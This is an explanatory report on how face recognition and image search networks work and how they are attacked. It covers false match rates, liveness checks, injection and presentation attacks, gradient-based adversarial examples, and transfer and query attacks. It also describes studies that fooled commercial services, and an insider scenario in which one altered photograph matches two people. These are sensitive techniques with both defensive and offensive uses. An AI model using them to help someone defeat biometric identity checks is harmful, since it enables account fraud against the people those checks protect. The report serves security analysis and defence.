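# Security Risks of Neural Networks in Face Recognition, Image Search and Similar Consumer Services

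## How face recognition and image search work, and where they can be attacked

Face recognition software compares faces in images to confirm that people are who they claim to be or to find out who they are. Image search compares a picture submitted by a user with other pictures and returns copies or similar ones. Most of these services now use neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers (parameters) that developers fit to example data instead of writing rules by hand. Phones use these networks to unlock for their owners, banks to check selfies before opening accounts, photo libraries to sort pictures by person, and search engines to find where a photograph first appeared.

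The networks make few mistakes on ordinary pictures, but someone who would profit from a mistake can try to cause one. They can attack the network itself, the camera, the phone, the app, the connection to the server or the stored data.

### One selfie, from camera to decision

*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), a study of remote identity checks, describes the usual procedure for opening a bank account on a phone. The app photographs an identity document, reads the document's chip if it has one, and takes a selfie to compare with the portrait on the document. Banks, benefit agencies and border authorities use versions of this procedure. The chip helps because its digital signature ties the portrait to the authority that issued the document. According to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of document fraud, many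 remote services have to work without a chip, and the reference portrait is then a phone photograph of a plastic card.

Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, describe how the selfie is processed next. A detector finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step locates the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, then turns and scales the crop so that the eyes are always in the same position. In an experiment that Kilany and Mahfouz cite, alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an early face network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of the errors.

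The network converts the aligned crop into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers that represents the face. Developers train the network so that embeddings of the same person are close together and embeddings of different people are far apart. The service computes one embedding from the selfie and one from the reference portrait. A stored face embedding is called a template.

How near is near enough? Many current systems scale every embedding to length 1 and measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers:

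sim(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

The result is 1 for two identical lists and around 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and the template is (0.6, 0.8). A new selfie with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Another person's selfie, with the embedding (0.96, −0.28), scores 0.576 − 0.224 = 0.352. If the service accepts everything above a threshold of 0.5, the first selfie passes and the second fails. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik and Hwang, 2026) describes the whole authentication process as extracting an embedding, measuring its distance from the template, comparing that distance with a threshold, and returning yes or no.

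A high score shows only that two images resemble each other, so an attacker may be able to get one with a photograph of the victim. Services that deal with strangers over the internet therefore add a liveness check, which is meant to establish that a real person is in front of a real camera. The customer gets through only by passing both the comparison and the liveness check.

Unlocking a phone follows the same steps but doesn't require sending an image to a server. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for log-in standards, describes a template that stays on the owner's device. An attacker therefore has no connection to tamper with and no central store of templates to steal.

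### Verification, identification and the false match rate

The bank's check is an example of verification, which compares one selfie with one claimed identity. Identification searches for one face among many, as when an operator checks whether a customer has already registered under another name. Both use the same embeddings, but a false match is much more likely in identification because the face is compared with many others.

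The standard measure is the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. Testers pair photographs of different people from a large collection and count the pairs that score above the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but turns away more genuine users. For verification, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets a maximum FMR of 1 in 10,000 and allows no more than 1 in 100 genuine comparisons to be wrongly refused. The previous FMR limit was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

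Take an impostor who makes no special effort and simply submits one stranger's face after another. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, each try fails with probability 0.9999, and the chance that at least one of thirty succeeds is

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

Under the older limit it would have been about 3%. The calculation assumes thirty different faces whose results are independent of each other, since submitting one face thirty times would mostly repeat the first result. Paik and Hwang's measurements agree with the estimate. They set the threshold of Amazon's commercial face comparison service to this FMR, tried thirty randomly chosen faces against each person in two public photo collections, and got in 0.29% and 0.33% of the time.

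A 0.3% risk is reassuring for one account holder but less so for an operator with many accounts. An attacker who does not care whose account it is can make thirty tries on each of 10,000 accounts and expect to enter about thirty of them, if nothing else stops the attempt. Limits on the number of tries per account do not prevent this.

Identification multiplies the chances within a single search. If a gallery holds N people and each comparison has a false match rate of ρ, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − ρ)^N. Set the FMR to 1 in a million, a hundred times stricter than NIST requires for verification, and search 100,000 faces:

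1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%.

Nearly one in ten searches for somebody who is not in the gallery would still return a stranger. NIST's guidelines allow a false result in at most 1 search in 1,000 when an identity service searches its records this way. By the same formula, an FMR of 1 in a million meets that limit only for galleries of up to about 1,000 people, and a gallery of 100,000 needs an FMR of roughly 1 in 100 million. The formula again treats comparisons as independent, but a real gallery can include relatives and twins, whose comparisons are not. NIST requires tests on a gallery of at least 90% of the intended size, so that operators do not extrapolate from a small one.

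Ordinary products can operate at strict settings. NIST runs an ongoing test of verification algorithms at a default FMR of 1 in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in a 2026 round, a newcomer, Iris ID, placed just ahead of the middle of a field of more than 350. Its highest ranking was for border-crossing photographs, where its algorithm wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs.

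Some searches have no threshold. The system returns the closest faces in order of similarity and a person reviews them, which suits a police investigation after the event. NIST reserves thresholds for automated uses such as aircraft boarding and access control, where false positives must be rare and staff seldom step in.

### One picture through image search

An image search user may want to find copies of a particular picture or other pictures of the same thing. These two kinds of search need different fingerprints.

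Services detect copies of an image with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint designed to change little when the image is resized or compressed. One common method shrinks the picture to a greyscale grid nine pixels wide and eight high, then records for each pair of neighbours in a row whether the left one is brighter. This gives eight bits per row, or 64 in total. To compare two pictures, the service counts the bits in which their hashes differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about half of them, while a copy saved at a lower quality may differ in two or three. The operator sets a limit, perhaps ten bits, and treats anything closer as a copy. Cryptographic hashes, which software uses to check downloads, can't detect altered copies because changing a single pixel produces an unrelated hash. Platforms use perceptual hashes to recognise known illegal or copyrighted images at upload, and some newer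 designs derive the hash from a neural network's embedding instead of from brightness.

To find similar pictures, an image search service computes an embedding, or list of numbers, just as a face recognition service does, but its network has been trained on pictures of many kinds of things. A photograph of a red armchair gets an embedding close to those of other red armchairs. The service stores an embedding for every picture in its index and returns the pictures whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. Comparing the query with billions of entries one at a time would take too long, so the software groups similar embeddings beforehand and searches only the groups most likely to contain a match, which means it occasionally misses one.

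A few wrong items in ranked search results do little harm, because a user looking for armchairs can ignore three sofas among twenty results. A system that automatically blocks uploads based on a hash match uses a threshold and, like a bank's face check, can make false matches or miss true ones. Image search is in one respect easier to attack than the bank's check, because it accepts uploaded files and doesn't require a live camera image. An attacker therefore has time to alter every pixel before sending the file.

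### Recognition for hire

An app can offer face recognition without containing a face network. Paik and Hwang cite published examples in which the operator pays a cloud provider, such as Amazon Rekognition or Tencent Cloud, to compare faces. The operator's software sends two images to the provider and receives a confidence score and suggested thresholds. The provider can also store the enrolled faces.

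This arrangement lets small companies use a network they could not have built, but every app that relies on the provider's network shares its weaknesses. Anyone can pay to use the service. Amazon charges a tenth of a US cent per comparison, so an attacker can study the network through their own account and send nothing to the target app until the attack is ready. Paik and Hwang say that finding the right provider is often easy, since providers advertise their customers and privacy rules can require an app to name the companies that handle face data.

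### Where an attacker can intervene

The table follows the path of an image from the camera inwards, and ends with the data behind the network.

| Point of attack | What the attacker does there |
|---|---|
| Scene | Shows the camera a print, a screen or a mask, or wears something that changes the embedding |
| Camera feed | Puts prepared images in place of the camera's output |
| App | Alters the app, or the device it runs on, so that it passes on other images |
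| Network connection | Swaps images on their way from the app to the server |
| Preprocessing | Exploits detection, cropping or resizing, so that the network receives something other than what a person would see |
| Model | Submits an image altered to produce a wrong embedding |
| Returned scores | Uses each score as a guide to the next attempt |
| Stored templates | Steals them, or replaces one with another |
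| Training data | Plants pictures from which the network learns a wrong association |

In a presentation attack, the attacker targets the scene by showing a fake to a real camera. The FIDO Alliance uses the international standard definition, which covers any presentation meant to interfere with the system, whether to pass as someone else or to escape recognition. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false images into the software in place of the camera's output. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on European adult websites, distinguishes the two attacks by where the attacker controls the camera stream, either in front of the lens or inside the software of a device the attacker owns.

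This difference determines which defences can work. A detector can look for the physical traces of a fake held in front of a lens, such as the texture of paper or the pattern of a screen. An injected image never passes through that lens, and *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* warns that it may bypass checks that depend on such traces. NIST's guidelines state that face comparison itself does not prevent injection. Presentation attack detection helps somewhat, because the forgery must still look like a live person, but NIST does not consider it sufficient.

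Rule-makers have come to this recently. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST told the news site FedScoop that the draft guidelines had dealt with masks and with pictures held up to a camera, and that the section on injection arrived only in the final version. Vocabulary is still settling too. Singal (2026), in *Beyond ‘deepfake’*, reports that the identity company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo have launched a taxonomy to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud. "Liveness" is one of the loose words. Some vendors mean only the detection of presentation attacks by it. Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, puts presentation and injection detection together under the term, and the wider sense is the useful one for a bank, which wants to know whether a customer is really there. (Laboratories report how many presentation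 attacks a check accepts and how many genuine users it rejects as attacks, under the abbreviations APCER and BPCER.)

False images can enter through the camera feed, the app or device itself, or the connection between the app and the remote system that makes the decision. Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium Biometrics listed these three entry points in a joint talk with Schuckers, covered in Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026). One company may make the phone, another write the liveness software in the bank's app, and a third run the comparison in the cloud. In answer to an audience question, Allgrove said vendors disagree about who is responsible if an image is swapped along the way. Some consider the data outside their responsibility once their software in the app has processed it. A bank can therefore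 buy sound components and still have a gap between two of them that no supplier has agreed to monitor.

NIST's guidelines put the duty on the organisation that runs the identity check. It must have technical means to gain confidence that the images came from a genuine sensor, and must exchange data only over authenticated, protected channels. This makes the organisation responsible to the public, at least where the guidelines apply. The suppliers' contracts determine how they divide the work.

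Attacks on the model differ in that the image may reach the network as the designers intended. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err, often with changes that people barely notice or don't notice at all. In face recognition, the attacker may want to be accepted as someone else (impersonation) or to avoid being recognised (dodging). An attacker with full knowledge of the network can calculate which small changes to the pixels move the embedding furthest. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs and often relies on transfer, which means preparing the image on their own network and hoping that it also fools the target. These categories overlap with the ones above. A pattern printed on a pair of glasses is an adversarial example delivered as a presentation attack, and the same pattern in a video file might be delivered by injection.

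Outsiders can attack a system much more easily if they can see its scores. A refusal alone shows only that a picture failed, but a rise in the score from 0.38 to 0.41 shows that the last change helped, and thousands of such changes can raise the score much further. Apps normally return only the decision, but the rented service behind the app returns scores to every paying customer.

Theft of templates would be more serious than theft of passwords because a person's face cannot be replaced. Paik and Hwang cite methods that rebuild a recognisable face image from an unprotected template, though they note that the usual standards treat such exposure as unrealistic in normal operation. Kilany and Mahfouz observe that poisoning, or planting bad training data, generally requires access to the training database. Developers who gather pictures from the open web give outsiders some of that access.

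### Average accuracy and the chosen input

Vendors often quote accuracy figures, which don't measure how well a network resists attack. Kilany and Mahfouz report that accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public test set of photographs, rose from 97% to above 99.8%, but they also describe networks of this type as easy to fool with adversarial examples. The accuracy score is an average over ordinary photographs of people who were not trying to deceive anyone.

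Suppose, for example, that one selfie in every 10,000 matched every template, and that all the others matched only their owners. A tester who drew selfies at random would measure a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, which is NIST's limit. But an attacker with a copy of a selfie that matched every template would get into every account on the first attempt. Real systems are far less uneven, but some faces do match more strangers than others. A master face, which is a synthetic face built to match as many different people as possible, exploits this.

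Biometric testers used to call comparisons between different people "impostor trials", but according to the definition that the FIDO Alliance reproduces, these comparisons do not accurately model how a system behaves when impostors are present. The false match rate (FMR) describes the weakest possible attacker, who presents a random face. It is a useful baseline, because a system that fails against this attacker will fail against any other. But testing more random pairs does not make it a measure of security. To assess security, testers have to search for inputs that fool the system, as an attacker would. Even then, a failed search shows only that those testers found nothing with their methods and budget.

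How much this matters depends on the harm a wrong answer does. When a photo library labels a cousin with the wrong name, the user corrects it with a tap. Nobody makes money by causing the error, and the developer can choose a lenient threshold so that the library misses fewer pictures. When a bank opens an account for a thief in someone else's name, the victim may first hear of it from a debt collector. Rejecting honest applicants also does harm. At NIST's limit of 1 refusal in 100, a million honest applicants produce up to 10,000 failed comparisons, some of them for people who need a benefit payment that week. NIST therefore forbids an identity service to decline an enrolment because of a search hit until a person has reviewed the result.

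An attack that rarely succeeds can still be profitable. Suppose that thirty tries on one account cost a fraudster $1 in total and that getting in is worth $500. If the thirty tries together have a 0.3% chance of success, the expected return is $1.50, so even a fraudster with no special skill makes a profit on average, provided that the liveness check does not stop the attempts and the operator does not notice them.

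## Theory and laboratory evidence on why image recognisers can be fooled

An attacker who submits random strangers' faces depends on luck to fool a network. If the attacker can instead calculate how the network's output responds to each pixel, finding an image that fools it becomes a standard optimisation problem. Researchers have known this for more than a decade, but they still disagree about why the networks are so easy to fool, and much of their evidence comes from conditions that favour the attacker.

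### A small change in the best direction

Let x be the attacker's photograph, with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1, and let f(x) be its embedding. The attacker adds a change δ to the photograph. To impersonate a victim whose template is t, the attacker looks for the δ that gives the highest value of

sim(f(x + δ), t), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

To dodge recognition, the attacker puts their own template in place of t and looks for the lowest value. The limit ε keeps the altered picture close to the original. Experimenters often set it at 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale used in image files.

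The usual method takes many small steps. At each one the attacker computes the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how fast the similarity rises or falls as each colour value increases. Developers compute the same kind of list when they train a network. The attacker then moves every value by a small amount α:

x′ ← P(x′ ± α · sign(gradient)),

with a plus for impersonation and a minus for dodging. P stands for projection, which brings back any value that has strayed too far. If a value started at 0.500 and ε is 0.008, three steps of 0.003 would take it to 0.509, and projection returns it to 0.508. It also keeps every value between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image.

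Close to any one photograph, a network behaves approximately like a weighted sum of its inputs, with the gradient supplying the weights. A face crop of 112 × 112 pixels, a common input size, has three colour values per pixel, or 37,632 in all. Suppose that every weight has the same size m, some positive and some negative, and let ε be 2/255. An attacker who raises the values with positive weights and lowers the others shifts the output by

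37,632 × 2/255 × m ≈ 295m.

Random noise of the same size also moves every value by 2/255, but up or down by chance, so most of the effects cancel. The typical shift is

√37,632 × 2/255 × m ≈ 1.5m.

The calculated change is 194 times as strong as the noise, though a person would probably notice neither. A network that works well on grainy photographs can therefore still fail on one that an attacker has altered.

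The sum alone doesn't prove that an attack will succeed, because real differences between faces also add up over 37,632 values. Suppose two people's photographs differ by 20/255 at every value. If those differences all line up with the weights, they move the output by 2,952m, and an attacker who can move it by only 295m fails. If they line up no better than chance, they move it by about 15m, and the attacker succeeds. The network is therefore less vulnerable when its weights closely match the ways real faces differ.

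### Why the networks have this weakness

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list several explanations proposed by other researchers, including the near-linearity just described, which they credit to Goodfellow and colleagues. If this explanation is right, the effect of an attack should grow in proportion to ε, and one large step should work nearly as well as many small ones. But near-linearity alone does not explain why the weights match real differences so poorly, as the example of the two faces shows.

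Other researchers blame the number of dimensions itself. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examined this idea, starting from a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues. Take a class of images, such as all pictures of pizza, and any classifier that assigns less than half of all possible images to that class. Let n be the number of colour values, γ the mean squared change that the attacker may make, and U the highest density of the class anywhere among the possible images. The classifier either gets a given picture of pizza wrong already or can be fooled by a change of that size, with a probability of at least

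1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)).

If pictures of pizza were spread evenly over all possible images, U would be 1. For the face crop above and a change of 2/255 at every value, the formula then gives 99.99%, and no improvement in training could help.

Real pictures of pizza occupy a tiny part of that space, since nearly all possible images look like static. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that real classes fill and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as n grows. That makes U so large that the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. A network that resists small changes could exist if the classes also lie far enough apart, but nobody has a practical way to check that for real photographs.

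Their experiments nevertheless showed the trend that the theorem predicts. They trained 192 networks on pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food, and synthetic images labelled by the program that generated them, with the same pictures shrunk to four sizes. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures. As the pictures grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side, that change fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for synthetic images. At the largest size, a typical change of about 2 brightness steps out of 255 was enough for the food pictures, even though that network had trained on attacked images. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only a modestly larger change than forcing any wrong answer. None of the pictures were sorted by whose face they showed, so the exact size of these drops may not carry over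 to face recognition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in geometry and the data or in the design of the networks.

Salvatore and colleagues attribute the problem to the networks themselves. They searched for images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Their first network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures with 3,072 colour values each. The images it assigned to a class with this confidence varied in effectively 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. Most of the high-confidence images looked like static. If the region that a network labels "cat" fills nearly the whole space of possible images, every photograph of a dog lies close to that region, and a small change is enough to make the network label it "cat".

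This account predicts that networks which resist attacks better have smaller regions, and that a random image lies further from those regions. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns across 18 networks. In the most robust networks, the number of directions fell to about 250, still far more than 10. The evidence is correlational, and they derived the causal link only for a simplified geometric model. They also point out that the changes that fool networks don't fool people, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every recogniser must have this weakness.

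They obtained a similar result for CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in a shared embedding space, much as image search engines do for text queries. A real photograph typically scores a similarity of about 0.3 with a vague caption such as "an image of a cat". They found images that looked like noise but scored at least 0.6 with their captions. The method worked equally well for a caption made of random letters. A very high similarity score is therefore weak evidence of a real match when someone could have chosen the image.

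Another explanation is that training rewards any pattern that helps to separate the classes, including faint textures that people don't notice or use. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) credits this account to Ilyas and colleagues, who called such patterns non-robust features because a small change to the image destroys them. On this view, the patterns carry real information about the class, and the attacker alters them. If this is right, different networks trained on similar pictures should share weaknesses, and a network that stops using the fragile patterns should lose some accuracy on ordinary images. *Ignition Phase* (2025) describes that loss as a common result of adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacked images.

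*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* tested this idea directly, using artificial data in which the experimenters had chosen which patterns were fragile. During adversarial training, the network dropped exactly those patterns. This supports the view that such training removes fragile patterns, but the experiment did not measure how far a commercial face network relies on them.

These explanations can all be partly true. A network that has learned many faint patterns has weights that respond little to real differences between faces, and a larger image has room for more such patterns. The explanations differ on whether better training can remove the weakness. If the theorem's assumptions hold, it cannot. Under the other explanations it could, but with some loss of accuracy or with networks much closer to human perception than today's. The practical implication is the same for an operator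 choosing a product now, because under none of these explanations is the weakness an isolated programming error that a supplier could patch.

### Attacks without access to the model

Gradient steps require the network's parameters, and Kilany and Mahfouz note that developers usually keep these private. An outsider has two main ways around this.

In a transfer attack, the attacker alters an image to fool a substitute network, often a free one, and then uses it against the target. An image tuned to one network may exploit quirks that the target lacks, so attackers often use several substitutes at once. *Adv-TGD* (2026), for example, computes its changes on three face networks and tests them on another that the attack has never used. *StyleAT* (2026), which uses seven networks in its test, measures transfer by dividing the success rate on each unseen network by the success rate on the network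 used to build the attack, then averaging the results. A score of 1 means that the attack works as well on unseen networks, on average, as on the one used to build it.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research as finding that attacks built in many steps fit the substitute network too closely and transfer poorly to other networks. *StyleAT* tested this for one recent attack and found that extra steps did not lower its transfer score. Whether extra steps reduce transfer probably depends on the kind of change the attacker makes.

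In a query attack, the attacker submits images to the target system and uses its outputs to guide the attack. The simplest version changes one colour value, reads the new score and repeats this for every value. Estimating the gradient for one step of the attack on a 112 × 112 face this way takes 37,633 queries, including one for the unaltered image. At the cloud price given earlier, a tenth of a US cent per comparison, each step would cost about $38 and fifty steps about $1,900. Practical methods change many values at once and need far fewer queries. Some attacks need only the system's accept or reject decisions, without the scores.

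### How much the attacker has to know

In *FACESEC* (2021), Tong, Chen and colleagues distinguished between two things an attacker might know about a face network: its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and its training data. They attacked five publicly available networks and measured dodging. In their main experiment, the networks had to identify which of 100 people was in a photograph, with one test photograph per person.

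Tong and colleagues concluded that knowing a network's architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing its training data. Invisible changes to the whole image, limited to 8/255, fooled the network FaceNet 83% of the time when the attacker knew neither. Knowing the training data did not change this rate, but knowing the architecture raised it to 100%. Simulated stickers on the cheeks and forehead succeeded 1% of the time when the attacker knew the training data and 92% when the attacker knew the architecture. The study's design may exaggerate the difference, because attackers without the real training data used other photographs of the same 100 people, so knowing the real data added little.

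Tong and colleagues also tested recognition of people who had not appeared in training, which is how a bank uses it, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Attackers with no knowledge of the target succeeded against FaceNet 13% of the time with stickers and 54% with a pattern on a pair of glasses, compared with 1% and 13% in the 100-person experiment. The researchers describe systems of this kind as more vulnerable, but the success rate of invisible changes fell from 83% to 55%. The stickers and glasses existed only as edits to image files, so these figures don't show how well the patterns would work once printed and captured by a camera.

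In its tests on unfamiliar people, the 2021 study used one face detector to align every photograph. Croft and colleagues later gave the attacker the same recognition network as the target, ArcFace, and varied the steps before it. They used 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities, seven face detectors, four ways of resizing and three published dodging attacks.

When attacker and target used the same face detector, the attacks succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. In the worst mismatch, an attack built with MediaPipe succeeded only 22% of the time against a system that cropped faces with OpenCV. The reverse attack, built with OpenCV and aimed at a system using MediaPipe, still succeeded 95% of the time. Three other detectors crop faces so similarly that swapping one for another made almost no difference. The overlap between two crops explained only about 15% of the variation in how much an attack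 weakened, so an operator can't predict the effect of a mismatch from the crops alone.

The method of resizing mattered much less, with one exception. When the attacker resized images by keeping single pixels and discarding their neighbours, one attack had almost no effect on systems that used any other method, leaving the similarity to the original photograph at 0.99. This is probably because the attack had altered only the few pixels that the attacker's method keeps.

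Attacks lost some strength even when the attacker knew the detector, because the altered pixels made it draw a slightly different box. For one attack, this raised the average similarity between the altered and original photographs from −0.58 to −0.30.

An attacker who doesn't know how a service crops faces can design the image to work with several detectors' crops at once. Croft and colleagues did this and raised one attack's success rate against OpenCV's crops from 66% to 90%. An unusual crop may defeat an attack copied from a published paper, but operators can't rely on it to stop an attacker who has planned for it.

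### The 2025 face recognition challenge

In most laboratory studies, researchers test their own attack or defence. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics in which the organisers made the attacks and the teams supplied the defences. The organisers altered faces using a public ArcFace network, which they kept out of the competition, so the entries faced transfer attacks. Teams received examples of ten attacks. The organisers then tested the entries on a private set of good-quality portraits, similar to visa photographs, with 44,000 dodging attempts and 220,000 impersonation attempts. Three of the four attacks in that set were new to the teams.

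In one track, teams had to recognise people despite the alterations. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the two best entries from different teams.

| Attack | Goal | Team-Roma (winner) | Gradient Ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of black lines | Dodging | 71.09% | 73.15% |
| Corrupted leading bits of pixel values | Dodging | 81.75% | 99.95% |
| Gradient noise in small patches | Dodging | 40.63% | 27.57% |
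| Gradient noise computed at several scales | Dodging | 14.00% | 20.81% |
| Gradient noise in small patches | Impersonation | 19.84% | 13.87% |
| Gradient noise computed at several scales | Impersonation | 6.10% | 10.86% |

The crudest attacks have the highest rates. Anyone can see a grid of black lines across a face, and a bank could reject such a picture for poor quality. These attacks also only stop the system from recognising someone, which doesn't help a thief who wants to enter another person's account. The thief would need to impersonate the account holder, and the rates in the impersonation rows range from 6% to 20%.

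Impersonation succeeded about half as often as dodging with the same kind of noise. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had found that forcing a particular wrong answer was only modestly harder than forcing any wrong answer, but their attacker had full access to the network. The results plausibly differ because a dodger can move the embedding in almost any direction, while an impersonator has to move it to a particular spot without being able to see the network.

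The winning team blurred each image slightly before recognition, which smooths out fine noise. Its system was also the most accurate on unaltered faces, with an equal error rate of 4.11%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly refuses genuine users. Even this system was far less accurate than NIST's limits for verification require. One team used adversarial training and finished last, but its result is poor evidence about adversarial training because its equal error rate on unaltered faces was 39.24%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

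The other track asked for a detector that flags altered images. The organisers scored entries with two measures borrowed from liveness testing. The best entry overall missed 0.19% of attacks (APCER) and wrongly flagged 3.47% of clean images (BPCER). A bank using it would turn away nearly 35,000 of every million honest applicants, in addition to any refused by the face comparison. A detector from Team-Roma flagged only 0.43% of clean images but missed 8.73% of attacks, largely because it performed poorly on the black grid. Tremoço and colleagues did not tailor the altered images to any entrant's detector. An attacker who knew which detector a service used could include it in the optimisation and try to fool both networks at once.

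### From laboratory figures to a working service

Published attack success rates depend heavily on the match threshold, and many experiments use lenient ones. *DiffAttack* (2026) sets its threshold at a false match rate of 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit that NIST sets for verification. In the tests for *Adv-TGD*, unaltered photographs counted as successful attacks 4.31% of the time on average, and 13.6% of the time against one network. Any success rate for impersonation should therefore appear with the rate for unaltered photographs.

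A lenient threshold makes dodging harder, because the system accepts weak resemblances and the dodger has to lower the similarity further. Croft and colleagues used a lenient threshold, with a false match rate of 1 in 20, so their dodging attacks would probably succeed more often against a stricter system.

Impersonation can succeed even at strict thresholds. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) describes an attack that generates a new face image to match a victim's embedding. The image need not stay close to an existing photograph. At high-security thresholds, the attack succeeded 76.83% of the time on an open-source network that the attacker knew fully, and between 32.63% and 89.27% of the time on three networks that the attacker didn't know. Two of the unknown networks were easier to fool than the known one, which the study attributes to how unevenly they spread faces over the embedding space.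 Keeping a network secret may therefore protect it less than expected.

Unlike many experiments, real log-ins limit the number of attempts. A query attack may need thousands of answers from the recogniser, but Paik and Hwang treat 5, 10 or 30 attempts as typical limits for an account. These limits do little against a transfer attack, because the attacker prepares the image elsewhere and may need to submit it only once.

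The 2025 challenge, the preprocessing study and the 2021 experiments all compared image files, without a liveness check, a phone that might detect tampering or staff who might review a suspicious application. Suppose an altered face passes the comparison 20% of the time and the attacker gets false images past the liveness check 1% of the time. If the two are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.2% of the time. They may not be independent, because an alteration made to fool the face network could also make the liveness check more or less likely to reject the image, and testing each part separately can't show whether it does.

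Image search has no liveness check to pass, so experiments on image files come closer to its real use.

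## Experiments on commercial face recognition services

Providers of commercial face recognition keep secret their networks and the steps that crop and align each face, and some report similarity on a scale they don't explain. To test how much protection this gives, researchers have used the services as ordinary customers, submitting pairs of images, reading the scores, and looking for images that the service would match to the wrong person. Some of these attacks start from a photograph of the person to be matched, while others start with no knowledge of that person.

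### One photograph that matches two people

Huang (2025), in *AdvFaceGAN*, attacked the face comparison services of Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud business), Tencent and Face++. For this transfer attack, Huang trained a network to make small pixel changes that fool several public face networks at once, and did not query the three services during training. The test paired photographs of 10 people with 100 targets, for 1,000 attempts per service. An attempt succeeded if the score passed the provider's recommended threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

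Huang's attack succeeded 79.3% of the time on Aliyun, 76.5% on Tencent and 89.8% on Face++. At that false match rate, chance resemblance explains almost none of these successes. Huang also ran nine older attacks on the same faces. One always succeeded against the three public networks it had full access to, but at most 2.7% of the time on the commercial services. Another, from 2023, slightly outperformed Huang's on all three services but visibly distorted the faces.

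Huang considered a fraud in which an employee helps an outsider get past a face recognition machine at work. The employee sends the administrator a new photograph for the staff database. It shows the outsider, but has been altered so that the software also matches it to the employee's earlier photographs. From then on, the machine recognises the outsider as the employee. A liveness check doesn't help, because the outsider is a real person in front of a real camera. The altered picture has to match both people, which it did in 62.1% of attempts on Aliyun, 58.4% on Tencent and 68.3% on Face++. Failures tended to involve two people of different sex or skin tone.

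These tests used image files and no attendance machine. The scenario also depends on an inattentive administrator. Huang used image-quality formulas to argue that nobody would notice the alteration, but the picture still shows the outsider, so anyone who knows the employee would see that the face is wrong.

How can one picture match two people who look nothing alike? Part of the answer is that match thresholds are low. For an FMR of 1 in 10,000, Paik and Hwang measured thresholds between 0.23 and 0.29 on four public networks. The embeddings of unrelated people have a similarity near 0, and a point midway between N such embeddings has a similarity of

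1/√N

with each of them. That is 0.71 for two people and 0.5 for four, far above the threshold. Nazari (2026), in *Masterface Attacks*, a self-published report, found this room on every public network tested: a single embedding could match any two to four randomly chosen people almost every time. The attacker still has to find an image that produces such an embedding.

### Faces built from a hundred scores

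*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) describes how to generate faces that look like someone else, for instance a woman when the attacker is a man, but that a face recognition service still matches to the attacker. The main commercial target was Amazon's face comparison service.

The attacker first prepares 100 synthetic faces that share a trait, such as being female. The service compares the attacker's photograph with each face and returns a score, which shows how far the photograph's embedding points towards that face's embedding. The attacker then computes embeddings of the same 100 faces with their own network and combines them, using weights calculated from the scores and corrected for overlap between the prepared faces. Another network turns the combined embedding into a picture. If the prepared faces were all female, the picture usually shows a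 woman, and it keeps part of what the service recognises in the attacker.

That part is large enough. If an embedding has d numbers and the prepared faces span k independent directions, a randomly placed embedding and its best copy within those directions have a typical similarity of

√(k/d).

With 100 directions and a 512-number embedding, this is about 0.44, again well above the thresholds that Paik and Hwang measured. About 43 directions would be enough to reach 0.29 on average.

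Unlike in most query attacks, the attacker chooses all 100 comparisons in advance and sends them together. A provider who looks for long runs of nearly identical images would find none. At Amazon's price, 100 comparisons cost ten cents. The correction also requires scores for all 4,950 pairs of prepared faces, which cost about $5, but the attacker buys those only once.

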